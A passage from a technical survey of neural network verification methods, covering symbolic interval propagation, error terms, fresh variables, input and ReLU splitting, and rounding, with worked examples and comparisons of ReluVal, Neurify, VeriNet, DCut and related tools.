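Henriksen and Lomuscio use such error terms in their verifier, VeriNet, and call the method error-based symbolic interval propagation. For each neuron, VeriNet stores one linear expression q(x), which assumes that every earlier unstable ReLU is on its lower line. It also stores a row of numbers, one for each earlier neuron. Each number is the largest change in q that would result from moving that neuron to its upper line. The calculation for one layer has four steps:

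1. Add the negative numbers in the row to q to get the lower expression, and add the positive ones to q to get the upper expression. Their extreme values over the input box are l and u.
2. If the ReLU is unstable, multiply both q and the row by s = u/(u − l).
3. Append the ReLU's own largest error, −ul/(u − l), to the row.
4. Multiply the expressions and the rows by the next layer's weights, and add the biases to the expressions.

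The input a − 1 has the expression 0.75x − 1 and the row (0.75), so step 1 gives l = −1.75 and u = 2. After the ReLU, the expression is 0.4x − 0.533 and the row is (0.4, 0.933). Adding both errors gives the upper expression 0.4x + 0.8, the same as under the shared slope. Error terms therefore do not tighten the bounds on h itself, but they help when a later layer combines h with another neuron that depends on a.

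Suppose the output neuron computes

p = (a + 1) − h

Since h = ReLU(a − 1), p equals a + 1 when a is below 1, and 2 otherwise. Its true range is [1, 2]. VeriNet's method subtracts the rows (0.75, 0) and (0.4, 0.933) entry by entry, and obtains the expression 0.35x + 1.533 with the row (0.35, −0.933). The computed range is [0.25, 2.93]. Separate slopes without error terms give

Eq_up = (0.75x + 1.75) − (0.3125x − 0.417) ≈ 0.4375x + 2.167

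Eq_low = (0.75x + 1) − (0.5x + 0.5) = 0.25x + 0.5

and a range of [0.25, 3.48]. The rule in Neurify's paper is thus tighter for h, but the method in its program is tighter for p. Which is better for a whole network depends on how often paths from the same unstable neuron meet again.

The same bookkeeping helps when comparing two outputs. Suppose a classifier has the outputs a and a + 0.5, and we want to prove that the second is always larger. Bounding each output first allows their difference, a − (a + 0.5), to be as large as −0.5 + 0.75 = 0.25, which leaves the property unproved. Subtracting the errors first removes e and gives −0.5, which proves it. Henriksen and Lomuscio attribute this refinement to Neurify and state it as a lemma. Their printed formula adds up the negative error differences, but an upper bound needs the positive ones. With the outputs a and 0.75x + 0.5, a verifier using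 the printed formula would certify that the second is always larger, although at x = 3 they are 3 and 2.75.

Error terms are closely related to the affine arithmetic that numerical analysts developed earlier. If ε₀ and ε₁ range over [−1, 1], then x = 1 + 2ε₀, e = 0.375 + 0.375ε₁ and

a = 1.125 + 1.5ε₀ + 0.375ε₁

The pairs (x, a) that these formulas allow fill a parallelogram. In higher dimensions, a shape made from a box in this way is a zonotope, which several verifiers propagate through the layers. Kern and colleagues group zonotopes with VeriNet's method because both preserve dependencies on hidden neurons and require parallel lines.

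### Debona's lower line

Parallel lines exclude the lower bound on ReLU(x) that suits the one-input example best, which is the unchanged expression x. Debona, Brix and Noll's program, therefore computes the lower and upper expressions independently. It keeps Neurify's upper line for Eq_up but uses a different rule for the lower one:

- If l_low + u_low ≥ 0, Eq_low stays unchanged.
- If l_low + u_low < 0, Eq_low becomes 0.

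The rule comes from a different measure of error. Where Wang and colleagues minimize the larger of a lower line's errors at the two ends of the interval [l, u], Brix and Noll minimize their sum. For a line through the origin with slope k, the sum is

−kl + (1 − k)u = u − k(l + u)

This sum is linear in k, so over slopes from 0 to 1 it is smallest at k = 1 when l + u is positive and at k = 0 when l + u is negative. On [−1, 3] the sum is 1 for k = 1 and 1.5 for Neurify's slope. The same choice of k minimizes the area between the line and the ReLU, which is (kl² + (1 − k)u²)/2.

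With this rule, the range of f in the one-input example is exactly [−1, 0]. But the rule is not best for every network. If a network outputs only ReLU(x), keeping x gives a looser lower bound than Neurify's slope does.

The abrupt switch between the two lines can also make the computed bound worse when the box shrinks, which cannot happen with plain interval arithmetic. On the smaller box [−1, 0.9], l + u is negative, so the lower line for ReLU(x) becomes 0. The lower expression for f is then −(x + 1), and its minimum of −1.9 is a worse bound than the one from the larger box. Kern and colleagues, whose verifier uses the same choice of lower line, solve this by storing every neuron's bounds from the larger box and replacing a bound only if the smaller box gives a tighter one.

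Brix and Noll also considered other upper expressions. An expression that is looser on average may still have a smaller maximum over the box, and so could verify more properties. They found no way to compute one without an unreasonable increase in running time.

### Substituting backwards through the layers

Because its bounds are not parallel, Debona cannot easily combine paths during a forward pass. Instead it traces them back from each neuron to the inputs, much like Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly, three other verification methods from 2018 and 2019. Wang and colleagues note that Fast-Lin relaxes the ReLU in a similar way to Neurify. A backward method starts with a neuron's weighted sum over the preceding layer. It collects all terms for each neuron in that layer, replaces the neuron with its upper or lower line according to the sign of the total, and repeats this until only inputs remain.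 Contributions from one hidden neuron can therefore cancel before the program chooses a line. For the upper bound on p = (a + 1) − h, the lower line h ≥ a − 1 gives p ≤ (a + 1) − (a − 1) = 2, which is exact. However, the bounds for each layer require a new pass through all the earlier ones, so the number of steps grows with the square of the number of layers. An ACAS Xu network has seven weight matrices, and going back from every layer after the first takes 1 + 2 + … + 6 = 21 steps, compared with six for a forward pass. Backward substitution can give better bounds than forward propagation with error terms only because it also works with lines that are not parallel. When each ReLU's two lines are parallel, both multiply the coefficients by the same slope, and the sign decides only whether the largest error enters the constant. If both methods use the same slopes, they then produce the same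 expressions in one layer, hence the same l and u in the next, and so the same bounds throughout.

### Fresh variables for chosen neurons

A forward pass that uses non-parallel lines can also preserve dependencies on hidden neurons, if the program gives some of those neurons their own variables. Paulsen, Wang and colleagues introduced this technique in *NeuroDiff* (2020) to compare two similar networks, a problem they had studied earlier in *ReluDiff*. Each variable in NeuroDiff stands for the difference between the outputs of two matching neurons. Kern and colleagues adapted the technique to single networks in DPNeurifyFV, where each variable stands for one neuron.

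Once the program has computed lower and upper expressions for an unstable neuron after its ReLU, it stores them and passes on a new variable as both bounds. Later layers add and subtract terms in this variable just as they do terms in the inputs. To compute a numeric upper bound, the program replaces the variable with the stored upper expression if its coefficient is positive and with the lower expression if it is negative. For a lower bound, it does the reverse.

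In the example, let a be such a variable, with the stored bounds

x ≤ a ≤ 0.75x + 0.75

The lower bound is the unchanged expression, as in Debona. The input a − 1 then lies in [−2, 2], which gives the lines

a − 1 ≤ h ≤ 0.5a + 0.5

For p = (a + 1) − h, the upper expression is (a + 1) − (a − 1) = 2. The lower expression is (a + 1) − (0.5a + 0.5) = 0.5a + 0.5, which is at least 0.5x + 0.5 and so at least 0. The computed range is [0, 2], and its upper end is exact.

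Adding more variables can undo the gain. If the stored expression for one fresh variable could contain others, a program would have to substitute repeatedly to compute numeric bounds. Paulsen and colleagues avoid this by storing every variable's bounds in terms of the network's inputs only. Introducing a new variable therefore discards how its neuron depends on earlier variables. If h also becomes a variable, its stored bounds are x − 1 and 0.375x + 0.875, and the a in h can no longer cancel against the a in a + 1. The range of p widens from [0, 2] to [−0.5, 3], which is looser than with no fresh variables.

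| Method | Computed range of p |
|---|---|
| Separate slopes, as in Neurify's paper | [0.25, 3.48] |
| Shared slope without error terms | [−0.15, 3.33] |
| Shared slope with error terms | [0.25, 2.93] |
| Unchanged lower expression, no fresh variables | [0, 3] |
| Unchanged lower expression, variable for a | [0, 2] |
| Unchanged lower expression, variables for a and h | [−0.5, 3] |
| True range | [1, 2] |

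Paulsen and colleagues give an example that compares a network with two inputs in [−2, 2] and two hidden layers to a copy with rounded weights. Bounding each network with Neurify and subtracting the results gives a range of [−21.83, 21.12] for the difference between their outputs, while ReluDiff gives [−3.11, 2.56]. NeuroDiff first replaces ReluDiff's constant bounds with sloped ones, which narrows the range to [−1.97, 1.42]. Adding one fresh variable for the first pair of hidden neurons narrows it further to [−1.65, 1.18].

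NeuroDiff assigns variables to the earliest unstable neurons, because their errors pass through the most layers. If N_k is the number of unstable neurons in layer k, it creates up to N₁ + N₂/2 + N₃/3 + … variables. Paulsen and colleagues tested this on an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons and a copy with less precise weights. They measured the bound on the output difference that one pass could prove, so smaller values are better:

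| Largest change per pixel (out of 255) | ReluDiff with Neurify's bounds | Fresh variables only | Sloped bounds only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1.60 | 1.47 | 1.06 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 3.80 | 3.77 | 2.39 | 1.30 |

Fresh variables on their own helped with small changes but had almost no effect at a change of 8. Paulsen and colleagues explain that the variables work well when much of the network is already stable. Adding them to sloped bounds, however, still reduced the result at a change of 8 from 2.39 to 1.30, so the value of a fresh variable depends on the quality of the expressions the program stores for it.

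Kern and colleagues found that prioritizing early layers, as NeuroDiff does, can fail when almost every neuron in a layer is unstable. All of the unstable neurons then receive new variables, and the symbolic bounds in later layers lose every term from before that layer, including the network's inputs. On one ACAS Xu network, the upper bound on an output first improved as they allowed more variables, then became much worse. DPNeurifyFV therefore limits the number of new variables in a layer to a fraction λ of the neurons that are not always off. Smaller values of λ prevented the deterioration. Within a layer, the new variables go to the unstable neurons with the widest concrete ranges. DPNeurifyFV adds none in the last hidden layer, because new variables there would have no later chance to cancel.

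To measure the effect of each part of DPNeurifyFV, Kern and colleagues ran it on four properties of all 45 ACAS Xu networks, a total of 180 problems. They allowed 60 seconds per problem and at most 20 fresh variables, with λ = 1/2. The program splits the input box whenever one pass cannot settle a problem, so looser bounds lead to more splits and longer running times. The times below cover only the problems that each version solved:

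| Version | Counterexamples found | Properties proved | Undecided | Total time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full program | 45 | 133 | 2 | 52.7 |
| NeuroDiff's rule for choosing variables | 45 | 133 | 2 | 76.4 |
| No fresh variables | 45 | 124 | 11 | 1,390.9 |

Removing the variables made the program about 26 times slower and left nine more properties unproved. Replacing the new selection rule with NeuroDiff's had a much smaller effect. On these networks, keeping variables for some hidden neurons mattered more than how those neurons were chosen.

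The experiment does not show that Neurify's released program would gain as much from fresh variables. The version tested without fresh variables propagates non-parallel expressions and has no record of hidden neurons, whereas Neurify's program already cancels errors from the same neuron. The experiment also covers only networks with five inputs, which suit DPNeurifyFV's strategy of splitting the input box.

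## From loose bounds to a verdict

When one pass leaves a property undecided, both programs divide the problem into smaller ones, for which they can compute tighter bounds. ReluVal cuts the input box into smaller boxes, while Neurify splits unstable ReLUs into their "on" and "off" cases.

### ReluVal's loop

ReluVal starts with the whole input box and does the following:

1. Compute an output range with symbolic intervals. If every value in the range meets the condition, this box needs no more work.
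2. Otherwise, run the network on the midpoint of the box. If the output violates the condition, report the midpoint as a counterexample and stop.
3. Otherwise, cut the box in half along one input and repeat the procedure for each half.

ReluVal has proved the property when no undecided box remains. If it reaches a preset number of iterations first, it reports a timeout.

In the one-input example, the first cut is at x = 1. On the right half, [1, 3], both ReLUs are on and the output is exactly −1. On the left half, [−1, 1], ReLU(x) is still unstable, so ReluVal bounds it between 0 and 1. The output's upper bound is then 1 − (x + 1) = −x and its lower bound is −(x + 1), which give the range [−2, 1]. A second cut, at x = 0, makes ReLU(x) stable on both pieces.

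| Box | State of ReLU(x) | Output range |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, 3] | Unstable | [−4, 3] |
| [−1, 1] | Unstable | [−2, 1] |
| [1, 3] | On | [−1, −1] |
| [−1, 0] | Off | [−1, 0] |
| [0, 1] | On | [−1, −1] |

After one cut, the ranges for the two halves combine to [−2, 1]. After two cuts, the three boxes give the exact range, [−1, 0].

The midpoint is easy to test but not always a good choice. If the limit on the steering angle were 15, testing the midpoint (5, 3) would give an angle of 11 and miss the counterexample at the corner (6, 5). Kern and colleagues' input-splitting program therefore uses information from the symbolic bounds to look for counterexamples.

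ReluVal normally stops at the first counterexample, but a user can let it continue and separate the safe parts of the box from the rest. Wang and colleagues did this for an ACAS Xu network that was supposed to advise "strong right". They fixed four inputs and let the distance to the intruder vary from 400 to 10,000 feet. ReluVal found violations only beyond about 6,402 feet.

### How fast the error shrinks

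Wang and colleagues use a theorem from interval analysis to show that cutting the box can make the output range as accurate as desired. Let w(X) be the width of the widest input interval, and let F be plain interval arithmetic applied to the network. The theorem requires a number L such that

w(F(X′)) ≤ L · w(X′)

for every box X′ inside X. Such an L exists for any ReLU network of finite size. If a program cuts each input interval into N equal parts and combines the output ranges of all the resulting boxes, the combined range is wider than the true range by at most

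2L · w(X) / N

Each small box has width w(X)/N, so its computed output range is at most L · w(X)/N wide. That range contains at least one true output, so it can extend past the true range by at most L · w(X)/N at either end. The factor of 2 accounts for the two ends. ReluVal's bounds are never looser than plain interval bounds, so the same limit applies to them.

For the one-input example, L = 2 because each ReLU's range is at most as wide as the box and the subtraction adds the two widths. With w(X) = 4, the error is at most 16/N, which is 4 for N = 4. Plain interval arithmetic then computes [−2, 0], where the actual error is 1.

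The formula makes the amount of computation look smaller than it is, because N counts the parts along only one input. With d inputs, there are Nᵈ boxes. Ten parts per input make 100,000 boxes for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, and even two parts per input make 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10²³⁶, for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. The ReluVal paper obscures this growth by using the same index for every input in its printed formula for the combined range. Read literally, that formula includes only the N boxes along the diagonal and leaves most of the input box unchecked. ReluVal itself splits only the boxes it cannot settle, so it often needs far fewer than Nᵈ.

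The constant L describes the interval calculation and may be much larger than the network's own Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the outputs can change as the inputs change. In the ten-layer linear network that repeatedly turns (a, b) into (a + b, a − b), the true ranges are 32 times as wide as the inputs, while L is 1,024. A network may therefore have a large L even if it has the low Lipschitz constant for which Wang and colleagues expect fast convergence.

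Even guaranteed convergence does not always lead to a verdict. In the one-input example on the box [−1, 2], the property f(x) ≥ −1 is true because the output range is still [−1, 0]. ReluVal's cuts fall at 0.5, −0.25, 0.125 and so on. They never land on 0, which lies one third of the way along the original interval, so one box always has 0 in its interior. If the right end of that box is b, ReluVal's lower bound on it is −(b + 1), which is always below −1. Cutting alone would never prove the property, although seven cuts would prove the weaker claim f(x) ≥ −1.01. Kern and colleagues accordingly say that their input-splitting program is not a complete verifier.

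### Choosing which input to cut

When a network has several inputs, ReluVal must select which input's range to split. It estimates how strongly each input affects the output by computing an interval for the output's rate of change with respect to that input (the gradient).

The forward pass records the possible slopes of each ReLU: [0, 0] if it is off, [1, 1] if it is on and [0, 1] if it is unstable. A backward pass then starts with the weights of the output layer. At each hidden layer, it multiplies the current intervals by the slopes of the ReLUs and then by the layer's weights, until it reaches the inputs. In the one-input example, the path through ReLU(x) contributes 1 · [0, 1] · 1 and the path through ReLU(x+1) contributes (−1) · [1, 1] · 1. The gradient interval is

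[0, 1] − 1 = [−1, 0]

This is as tight as possible, because f has slope −1 for negative x and slope 0 for positive x.

The dependency problem can also affect gradient intervals. If a network subtracts one copy of ReLU(x) from another on [−1, 3], the backward pass computes [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1], although the output never changes.

For each input, ReluVal multiplies the largest absolute value in the gradient interval by the width of the input's range, then splits the range of the input with the largest product. This product, which interval analysts call the smear value, does not depend on the units of measurement. If a program measured distance in thousands of feet, the gradient would be 1,000 times larger and the width 1,000 times smaller. This matters for ACAS Xu, where property φ₅ lets the ownship's speed vary by 300 feet per second but the intruder's heading by only 0.005 radians.

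The steering network shows why the choice of input matters. Its gradient is 1 for the distance x and 2 for the angle y, and their ranges have widths of 2 and 4. The smear values are therefore 2 and 8, so ReluVal would cut y. Suppose a program used only plain intervals:

| Cut | Ranges for the two halves | Combined range |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | [0, 22] |
| x at 5 | [1, 20] and [2, 21] | [1, 21] |
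| y at 3 | [2, 16] and [6, 20] | [2, 20] |

Splitting the range of y once proves that the steering angle never exceeds 20, but splitting the range of x once does not. In the ReluVal paper, Wang and colleagues use the range [2, 20] to illustrate bisection.

Their pseudocode for this choice differs from their formula because it multiplies the width by the upper end of the gradient interval without taking absolute values. An input with the gradient interval [−5, −4] would get a negative score, even though it strongly affects the output. This error cannot make a proof invalid, because any cut is sound, but it can waste many cuts on inputs that barely affect the output. Liu and colleagues instead use the larger of the two ends' absolute values.

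### Inputs that push the output in one direction

If an input's gradient interval contains no negative numbers or no positive numbers, the output is monotonic in that input, so the smallest and largest outputs occur at the ends of the input's range. ReluVal can therefore replace the range with its two end values and analyse each separately, which leaves one fewer input to split.

In the one-input example, the gradient interval [−1, 0] contains no positive numbers, so running the network at both ends of the box gives the exact range without any cuts. The outputs are f(−1) = 0 and f(3) = −1, so the range is [−1, 0]. The same test proves that f(x) ≥ −1 on [−1, 2], which repeated cutting would never do.

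This shortcut works for upper and lower limits on an output, but not for a property that forbids a band of values between them. If the forbidden band were [−0.6, −0.4], both ends of the box would give acceptable outputs, but x = −0.5 would give the forbidden output −0.5.

### How Neurify splits a ReLU

Splitting one pixel's range does little to narrow the computed output range of an image classifier. Suppose an output's linear expression has the same coefficient for all 784 pixels, and their ranges are equally wide. Splitting one pixel's range in half narrows the computed output range on each half by 1/1,568, or about 0.06%. Choosing a better pixel cannot help much when the influence is spread over so many pixels.

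Neurify therefore divides the problem at an unstable ReLU. This is the procedure that Wang and colleagues call directed constraint refinement:

1. Compute linear bounds on the outputs, and ask a linear-programming solver whether any allowed input could violate the property according to these bounds. If not, the property holds.
2. If the solver finds such an input, run the real network on it. If the output violates the property, report a counterexample.
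3. Otherwise, choose the unstable ReLU whose input has the greatest effect on the output, as measured by the gradient.
4. Split that ReLU into two cases. If Eq is the expression for its input, one case adds the constraint Eq ≤ 0 and sets the ReLU's output to 0. The other adds Eq > 0 and sets the output to Eq. Repeat the procedure for each case.

For a handwritten 7, the condition in step 1 is that the lower expression for y₇ is smaller than the upper expression for some other digit's output. The solver's only variables are the pixels. A solver is needed because a constraint such as x − 2y ≤ 0 gives the set of allowed inputs a slanted side. Liu and colleagues' reimplementation multiplies the gradient in step 3 by the width of the neuron's range, which gives a product similar to the smear value for inputs.

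The one-input example shows the whole procedure. Let x range over [−1, 3], and suppose the property is f(x) ≥ −1.5. Neurify's lower expression is −0.25x − 1, so the solver looks for an input with

−0.25x − 1 < −1.5

which means x > 2. It may return x = 3, where the lower expression is −1.75. The real network outputs −1 there, so this is a false alarm. Neurify then splits ReLU(x), the only unstable ReLU:

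- If x ≤ 0, the output is −(x + 1). It is below −1.5 only if x > 0.5, which contradicts x ≤ 0.
- If x > 0, the output is x − (x + 1) = −1, which is never below −1.5.

The solver finds no solution in either case, which proves the property. The two cases also give the exact output range, [−1, 0]. Without gradients, ReluVal needed two cuts to get this range, and it succeeded because a midpoint happened to fall exactly on 0. Neurify always splits at the bend in the ReLU, so it works just as well on the box [−1, 2].

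### What the completeness proof assumes

With n unstable ReLUs, Neurify may have to check 2ⁿ cases. The smallest MNIST network that Wang and colleagues tested with Neurify has 48 ReLUs, which could produce about 280 trillion cases if all of them were unstable. Neurify avoids checking most of these when it can settle a case before splitting every ReLU.

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues prove that the result is exact once Neurify has split all n unstable ReLUs. They argue that every ReLU is then linear in each of the 2ⁿ cases, so each case has exact output expressions, and the cases together give the function that the network computes.

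The argument uses a single expression, Eq, for each ReLU's input, which is a simplification according to the paper's main text. The single expression is correct in the first layer with an unstable ReLU, but in later layers the lower and upper expressions may differ. When they do, the ReLU's true input is usually not a linear function of the network's inputs, so no single linear constraint separates the network inputs that turn the ReLU on from those that turn it off.

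The neuron h = ReLU(a − 1), with a = ReLU(x) and x in [−1, 3], shows the difficulty. Neurify's bounds on its input are

0.75x − 1 ≤ a − 1 ≤ 0.75x − 0.25

The ReLU switches at x = 1, but the lower expression crosses 0 at x = 4/3 and the upper one at x = 1/3. If a program used the upper expression as Eq, it would treat the ReLU as on at x = 0.5 and compute h = −0.5 instead of 0. If it used the lower expression, it would treat the ReLU as off at x = 1.2 and compute h = 0 instead of 0.2.

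Liu and colleagues use three cases instead of two. The ReLU is on if the lower expression is at least 0, and off if the upper expression is at most 0. In the remaining case, the lower expression is at most 0 and the upper one is at least 0, so the state is uncertain. In the example, this case covers inputs from 1/3 to 4/3. Splitting every ReLU once in this way does not make the result exact. Liu and colleagues write that none of the three cases introduces an overapproximation, and no case needs a new sloped line, but in the uncertain case the bounds on h are still 0 and 0.75x − 0.25. At x = 1 the upper bound is 0.5, although h is 0.

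The completeness argument works if the program recomputes its expressions after each split and splits ReLUs in earlier layers first. Splitting ReLU(x) gives two cases. If x ≤ 0, then a = 0 and a − 1 = −1, so the ReLU in h is off. If x > 0, then a = x and the input to h is exactly x − 1, so splitting at x = 1 is also exact. In general, once every ReLU in the earlier layers is stable, the next layer's expressions are exact and two cases are enough for each of its ReLUs.

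However, Neurify uses gradients to choose which ReLU to split, and may pick one in a late layer first. To guarantee an answer, it would also have to rewrite older constraints with the newer, exact expressions. Otherwise the solver might return an input that does not produce the assumed pattern of "on" and "off" ReLUs. Running the real network would expose this false counterexample, but Neurify might have no unstable ReLU left to split.

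### Few inputs or many inputs

Splitting the input box works well when a network has few inputs. It needs no solver, because each piece is also a box, and one split can make many ReLUs stable. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs but only five inputs, so splitting each input a few times can produce much smaller boxes.

With hundreds of inputs, splitting ReLUs is usually better. The number of subproblems then depends on how many ReLUs are unstable, and there may be few of these even for a large image if the allowed change per pixel is small. On their MNIST networks, Wang and colleagues found that splitting ReLUs settled more cases than input bisection with the same sloped bounds. A solver can also handle input sets that are not boxes, such as all images within a given total change of the original. However, each split guarantees only that the chosen ReLU becomes linear, and the solver has to handle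 more constraints as the splits accumulate.

How well bisecting the input ranges works depends on how many inputs can vary independently. If a property concerns only the brightness of an image, every pixel changes by the same amount, so a single number describes the change. Neurify checks such properties by bisecting the ranges of all the pixels together, even for a driving network with 30,000 inputs.

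### Cutting the box at an angle

*Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) combines features of both approaches. It cuts the input space along the plane where a chosen ReLU switches, but still computes bounds with symbolic intervals. Hjort and Rezine presented the method and their program, DCut, at the Design, Automation & Test in Europe conference.

Their example is a network that computes the larger of two inputs, x and y, both between 0 and 1:

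ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x) = max(x, y)

The output never exceeds 1. Neurify's relaxation encloses ReLU(y − x) between ½(y − x) and ½(y − x + 1), so its upper bound on the output is ½(x + y + 1), which reaches 1.5. Splitting the ranges of x and y into smaller boxes never brings the bound down to 1, because one box always contains the corner (1, 1), and the line x = y, where the ReLU switches, passes through that box. If the box is a square with side s, the upper bound on it is 1 + s/2.

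Hjort and Rezine conclude that ordinary input splitting has difficulty terminating on such a network. This is true of splitting alone, but ReluVal's monotonicity test would settle this example immediately. The gradient interval is 1 − [0, 1] = [0, 1] for x and [0, 1] for y, so the largest output must occur at (1, 1), where it is 1.

DCut cuts the square along x = y. It does this by introducing new variables, one of which measures the distance from the cut:

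x′ = (y − x)/√2

y′ = (x + y)/√2

In the half where y ≥ x, a linear-programming solver finds that x′ lies between 0 and √2/2 and y′ between 0 and √2. DCut treats the change of variables as an extra linear layer in front of the network, so the symbolic intervals can start from a box again. The ReLU that receives y − x = √2x′ is on throughout this box.

The output expression is (x′ + y′)/√2, and its upper bound is still 1.5 because the box in the new variables is larger than the half-square it encloses. Its worst corner corresponds to x = 0.5 and y = 1.5, which is outside the original square. DCut therefore runs a second pass in the original variables and keeps both ReLUs fixed as on. The output expression becomes x + (y − x) = y, which is at most 1. In the other half, the second ReLU is off and the output is x, which is also at most 1, so one cut is enough to prove the property.

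For a neuron whose lower and upper expressions differ, DCut uses the same three cases as Liu and colleagues, and drops any case that no allowed input satisfies. It also keeps the tighter of the new numerical bounds and those from earlier passes. Hjort and Rezine prove that the method is sound, but they do not guarantee that it terminates, because the ReLU may remain unstable in the uncertain case.

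They compared DCut with ReluVal on the ACAS Xu networks:

| Measure | All properties | Property 1 | Property 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCut analysed fewer subproblems | 93.53% of cases | 86.36% | 100% |
| DCut had a lower average depth | 45.82% of cases | 22.72% | 87.17% |
| DCut was faster | 11.58% of cases | – | – |

In one case for property 3, DCut proved the result by splitting the problem into 64 subproblems that it could prove safe, compared with 33,000 for ReluVal. In a case for property 1, DCut needed 17,532 and ReluVal 621,592. Hjort and Rezine state in their conclusion that DCut has a lower average depth, meaning the number of cuts needed to reach such a subproblem, but their figures show this in fewer than half of the cases. They suggest that DCut settles the easy regions early, which leaves mainly the difficult ones for deeper cuts.

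The angled cuts may not account for all of the large reduction in subproblems. DCut also uses Neurify's sloped bounds and stores earlier results. If the version of ReluVal in the comparison used constant bounds, as its paper describes, some of the improvement would come from the sloped bounds. Comparing angled cuts with ordinary cuts under the same bounds would separate these effects.

DCut was usually slower despite analysing fewer subproblems, because each cut requires several calls to a linear-programming solver. It finished in under 10 seconds in 90.62% of cases, and the longest run took about 146 seconds. Hjort and Rezine suspect that angled cuts are most useful when a property depends on a strong relationship between several inputs, and propose using methods that need less computation for other properties.

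## Computing cost, rounding and program errors

When ReluVal or Neurify divides a problem, it repeats the symbolic propagation for every piece, so the total running time depends heavily on how long one pass takes. Each pass also rounds millions of numbers, and a verifier that ignores the rounding can report a false proof.

### The cost of one layer

To run a network on a single input, a program multiplies each weight by one number. In symbolic propagation it multiplies each weight by a row of coefficients, one per network input plus a constant. Suppose a layer has m neurons, receives n values and belongs to a network with d inputs. It then takes

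m·n multiplications for one input point

m·n·(d + 1) multiplications for one symbolic bound

| Layer | Network inputs | One input point | One symbolic bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 50 × 50 | 5 | 2,500 | 15,000 |
| MNIST, 512 × 512 | 784 | 262,144 | 205,783,040 |

The first hidden layer needs no multiplications, because its weights and biases are already the coefficients of the symbolic expressions. In a later layer, computing a bound takes as much computation as 6 test runs of that layer on ACAS Xu and 785 on the MNIST network. Keeping separate lower and upper expressions doubles this work, unless the two are parallel and share a single row of coefficients.

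VeriNet's error terms add one number to each row for every unstable neuron in earlier layers. In the 512 × 512 layer, this adds at most 512 numbers to the 785 coefficients. A row then has at most 1,297 numbers, which is still fewer than the 1,570 in two separate rows.

Turning the expressions into numeric bounds takes far fewer multiplications, about 402,000 per bound for 512 neurons. Henriksen and Lomuscio nevertheless found that this step dominated the running time on some networks. The program has to check the sign of every coefficient, so it cannot use fast matrix routines directly. Solving linear programs usually took less than 10% of VeriNet's time, although adding and removing constraints sometimes took close to 40%.

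### Memory and convolutions

In a network with d inputs, a layer of n neurons needs n(d + 1) numbers per bound. At four bytes per number, this is 1,200 bytes for an ACAS Xu layer and 1.6 megabytes for a 512-neuron MNIST layer. The driving network that Wang and colleagues analysed with Neurify has 30,000 inputs and 9,600 neurons in its first layer. Storing full rows for that layer would take about 1.15 gigabytes per bound.

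Most of those coefficients are zero, because the first layer is convolutional. Each neuron reads a patch of 5 × 5 pixels in three colours, so at most 75 of its 30,000 coefficients can be nonzero. A program could save memory by storing only these. The saving would be smaller in later layers, because their neurons depend on larger parts of the image.

Convolutions also reduce the number of multiplications. The coefficients of one pixel, collected from all neurons in a layer, form an array with the same layout as the layer. A program can apply the convolution to this array as it would to an image, then repeat this for every other pixel and for the constants. In Neurify's convolutional MNIST network, the second layer has 1,568 neurons, each with 256 inputs. Computing one symbolic bound for every neuron in this layer takes about 315 million multiplications in total, compared with 3.9 billion if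 the layer were fully connected.

A program that makes only one pass can discard a layer's rows once it has computed the next layer. VeriNet keeps them, because splitting a ReLU changes only that neuron and the layers after it. On the largest network that Henriksen and Lomuscio tested, the first pass usually took more than 60 seconds. Starting from scratch each time would have limited a process to 60 subproblems in an hour, but with the stored rows each process explored close to 6,000. (They give the limit as 360, which does not fit their own figure of 60 seconds.)

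### Sharing the work among threads

Processor threads can work on different subproblems at the same time, but nobody knows in advance how long each subproblem will take. Wang and colleagues found that a few slow threads were often still working on difficult parts of the input box while most others were idle. Starting a new thread for every small box would also waste time. ReluVal therefore looks for the parts that seem likely to need many more cuts and redistributes them among the threads. Neurify similarly rebalances its threads' queues at intervals and gives each thread its own copy of the linear-programming solver.

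VeriNet's processes hand over subproblems only when the shared queue is running low. A process hands over the subproblem with the fewest splits so far, because it probably has the most work left. The receiving process gets two numeric bounds per neuron and a list of the splits, and must recompute all expressions. For a network with 1,024 hidden neurons, the bounds take about 8 kilobytes, whereas one set of coefficient rows takes 3.2 megabytes.

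Memory can limit the number of threads Neurify uses. On a server with 128 gigabytes of memory, Henriksen and Lomuscio had to reduce it to seven threads for the MNIST network with 1,024 ReLUs when each pixel could change by 10, and to four when each could change by 15. They note that Neurify explores its cases recursively, and that they chose a queue for VeriNet to save memory.

### How rounding can produce a false proof

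Computers normally use floating-point arithmetic, which stores each number as a limited number of leading digits and an exponent. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 leading binary digits, or about seven decimal ones, so the computer has to round most results.

In the ReluVal paper, Wang and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose output lies in [0.00000001, 0.00000002]. If the arithmetic is precise only to seven decimal places, both limits become 0. A weight of 1,000 in the next layer should produce [0.00001, 0.00002], but the program would compute [0, 0] and wrongly report a proof that the value is never positive.

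The example simplifies how floating-point numbers behave. A 32-bit floating-point number can represent 0.00000001 quite accurately because it has an exponent. The program loses precision when it adds a small number to a much larger one. In 32-bit arithmetic, 1 + 0.00000001 gives 1, and subtracting 1 afterwards gives 0.

Outward rounding prevents such false bounds by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. In the example, it gives [0, 0.0000001] and then [0, 0.0001]. The second interval is ten times as wide as the correct one but contains every correct value. If a program rounds every operation this way, its final range will contain the exact output range of the network. Wang and colleagues found 32-bit numbers precise enough for the ACAS Xu properties. Higher precision would tighten the bounds but would not by itself make them sound.

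### Rounding an expression

Rounding a single number outward means rounding a lower bound down and an upper bound up. For a coefficient in a linear expression, the safe direction depends on the sign of the input. Suppose a program keeps two decimal places and has to store the upper expression x/3 for x in [−1, 3]. Neither 0.34x nor 0.33x is a valid upper bound on the whole interval, because 0.34x is −0.34 at x = −1, where the correct value is about −0.333, and 0.33x is 0.99 at x = 3, where the correct value is 1.

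The program can instead move the error into the constant. If it replaces a coefficient a by a nearby number a′, the expression changes by at most

|a − a′| · max |x|

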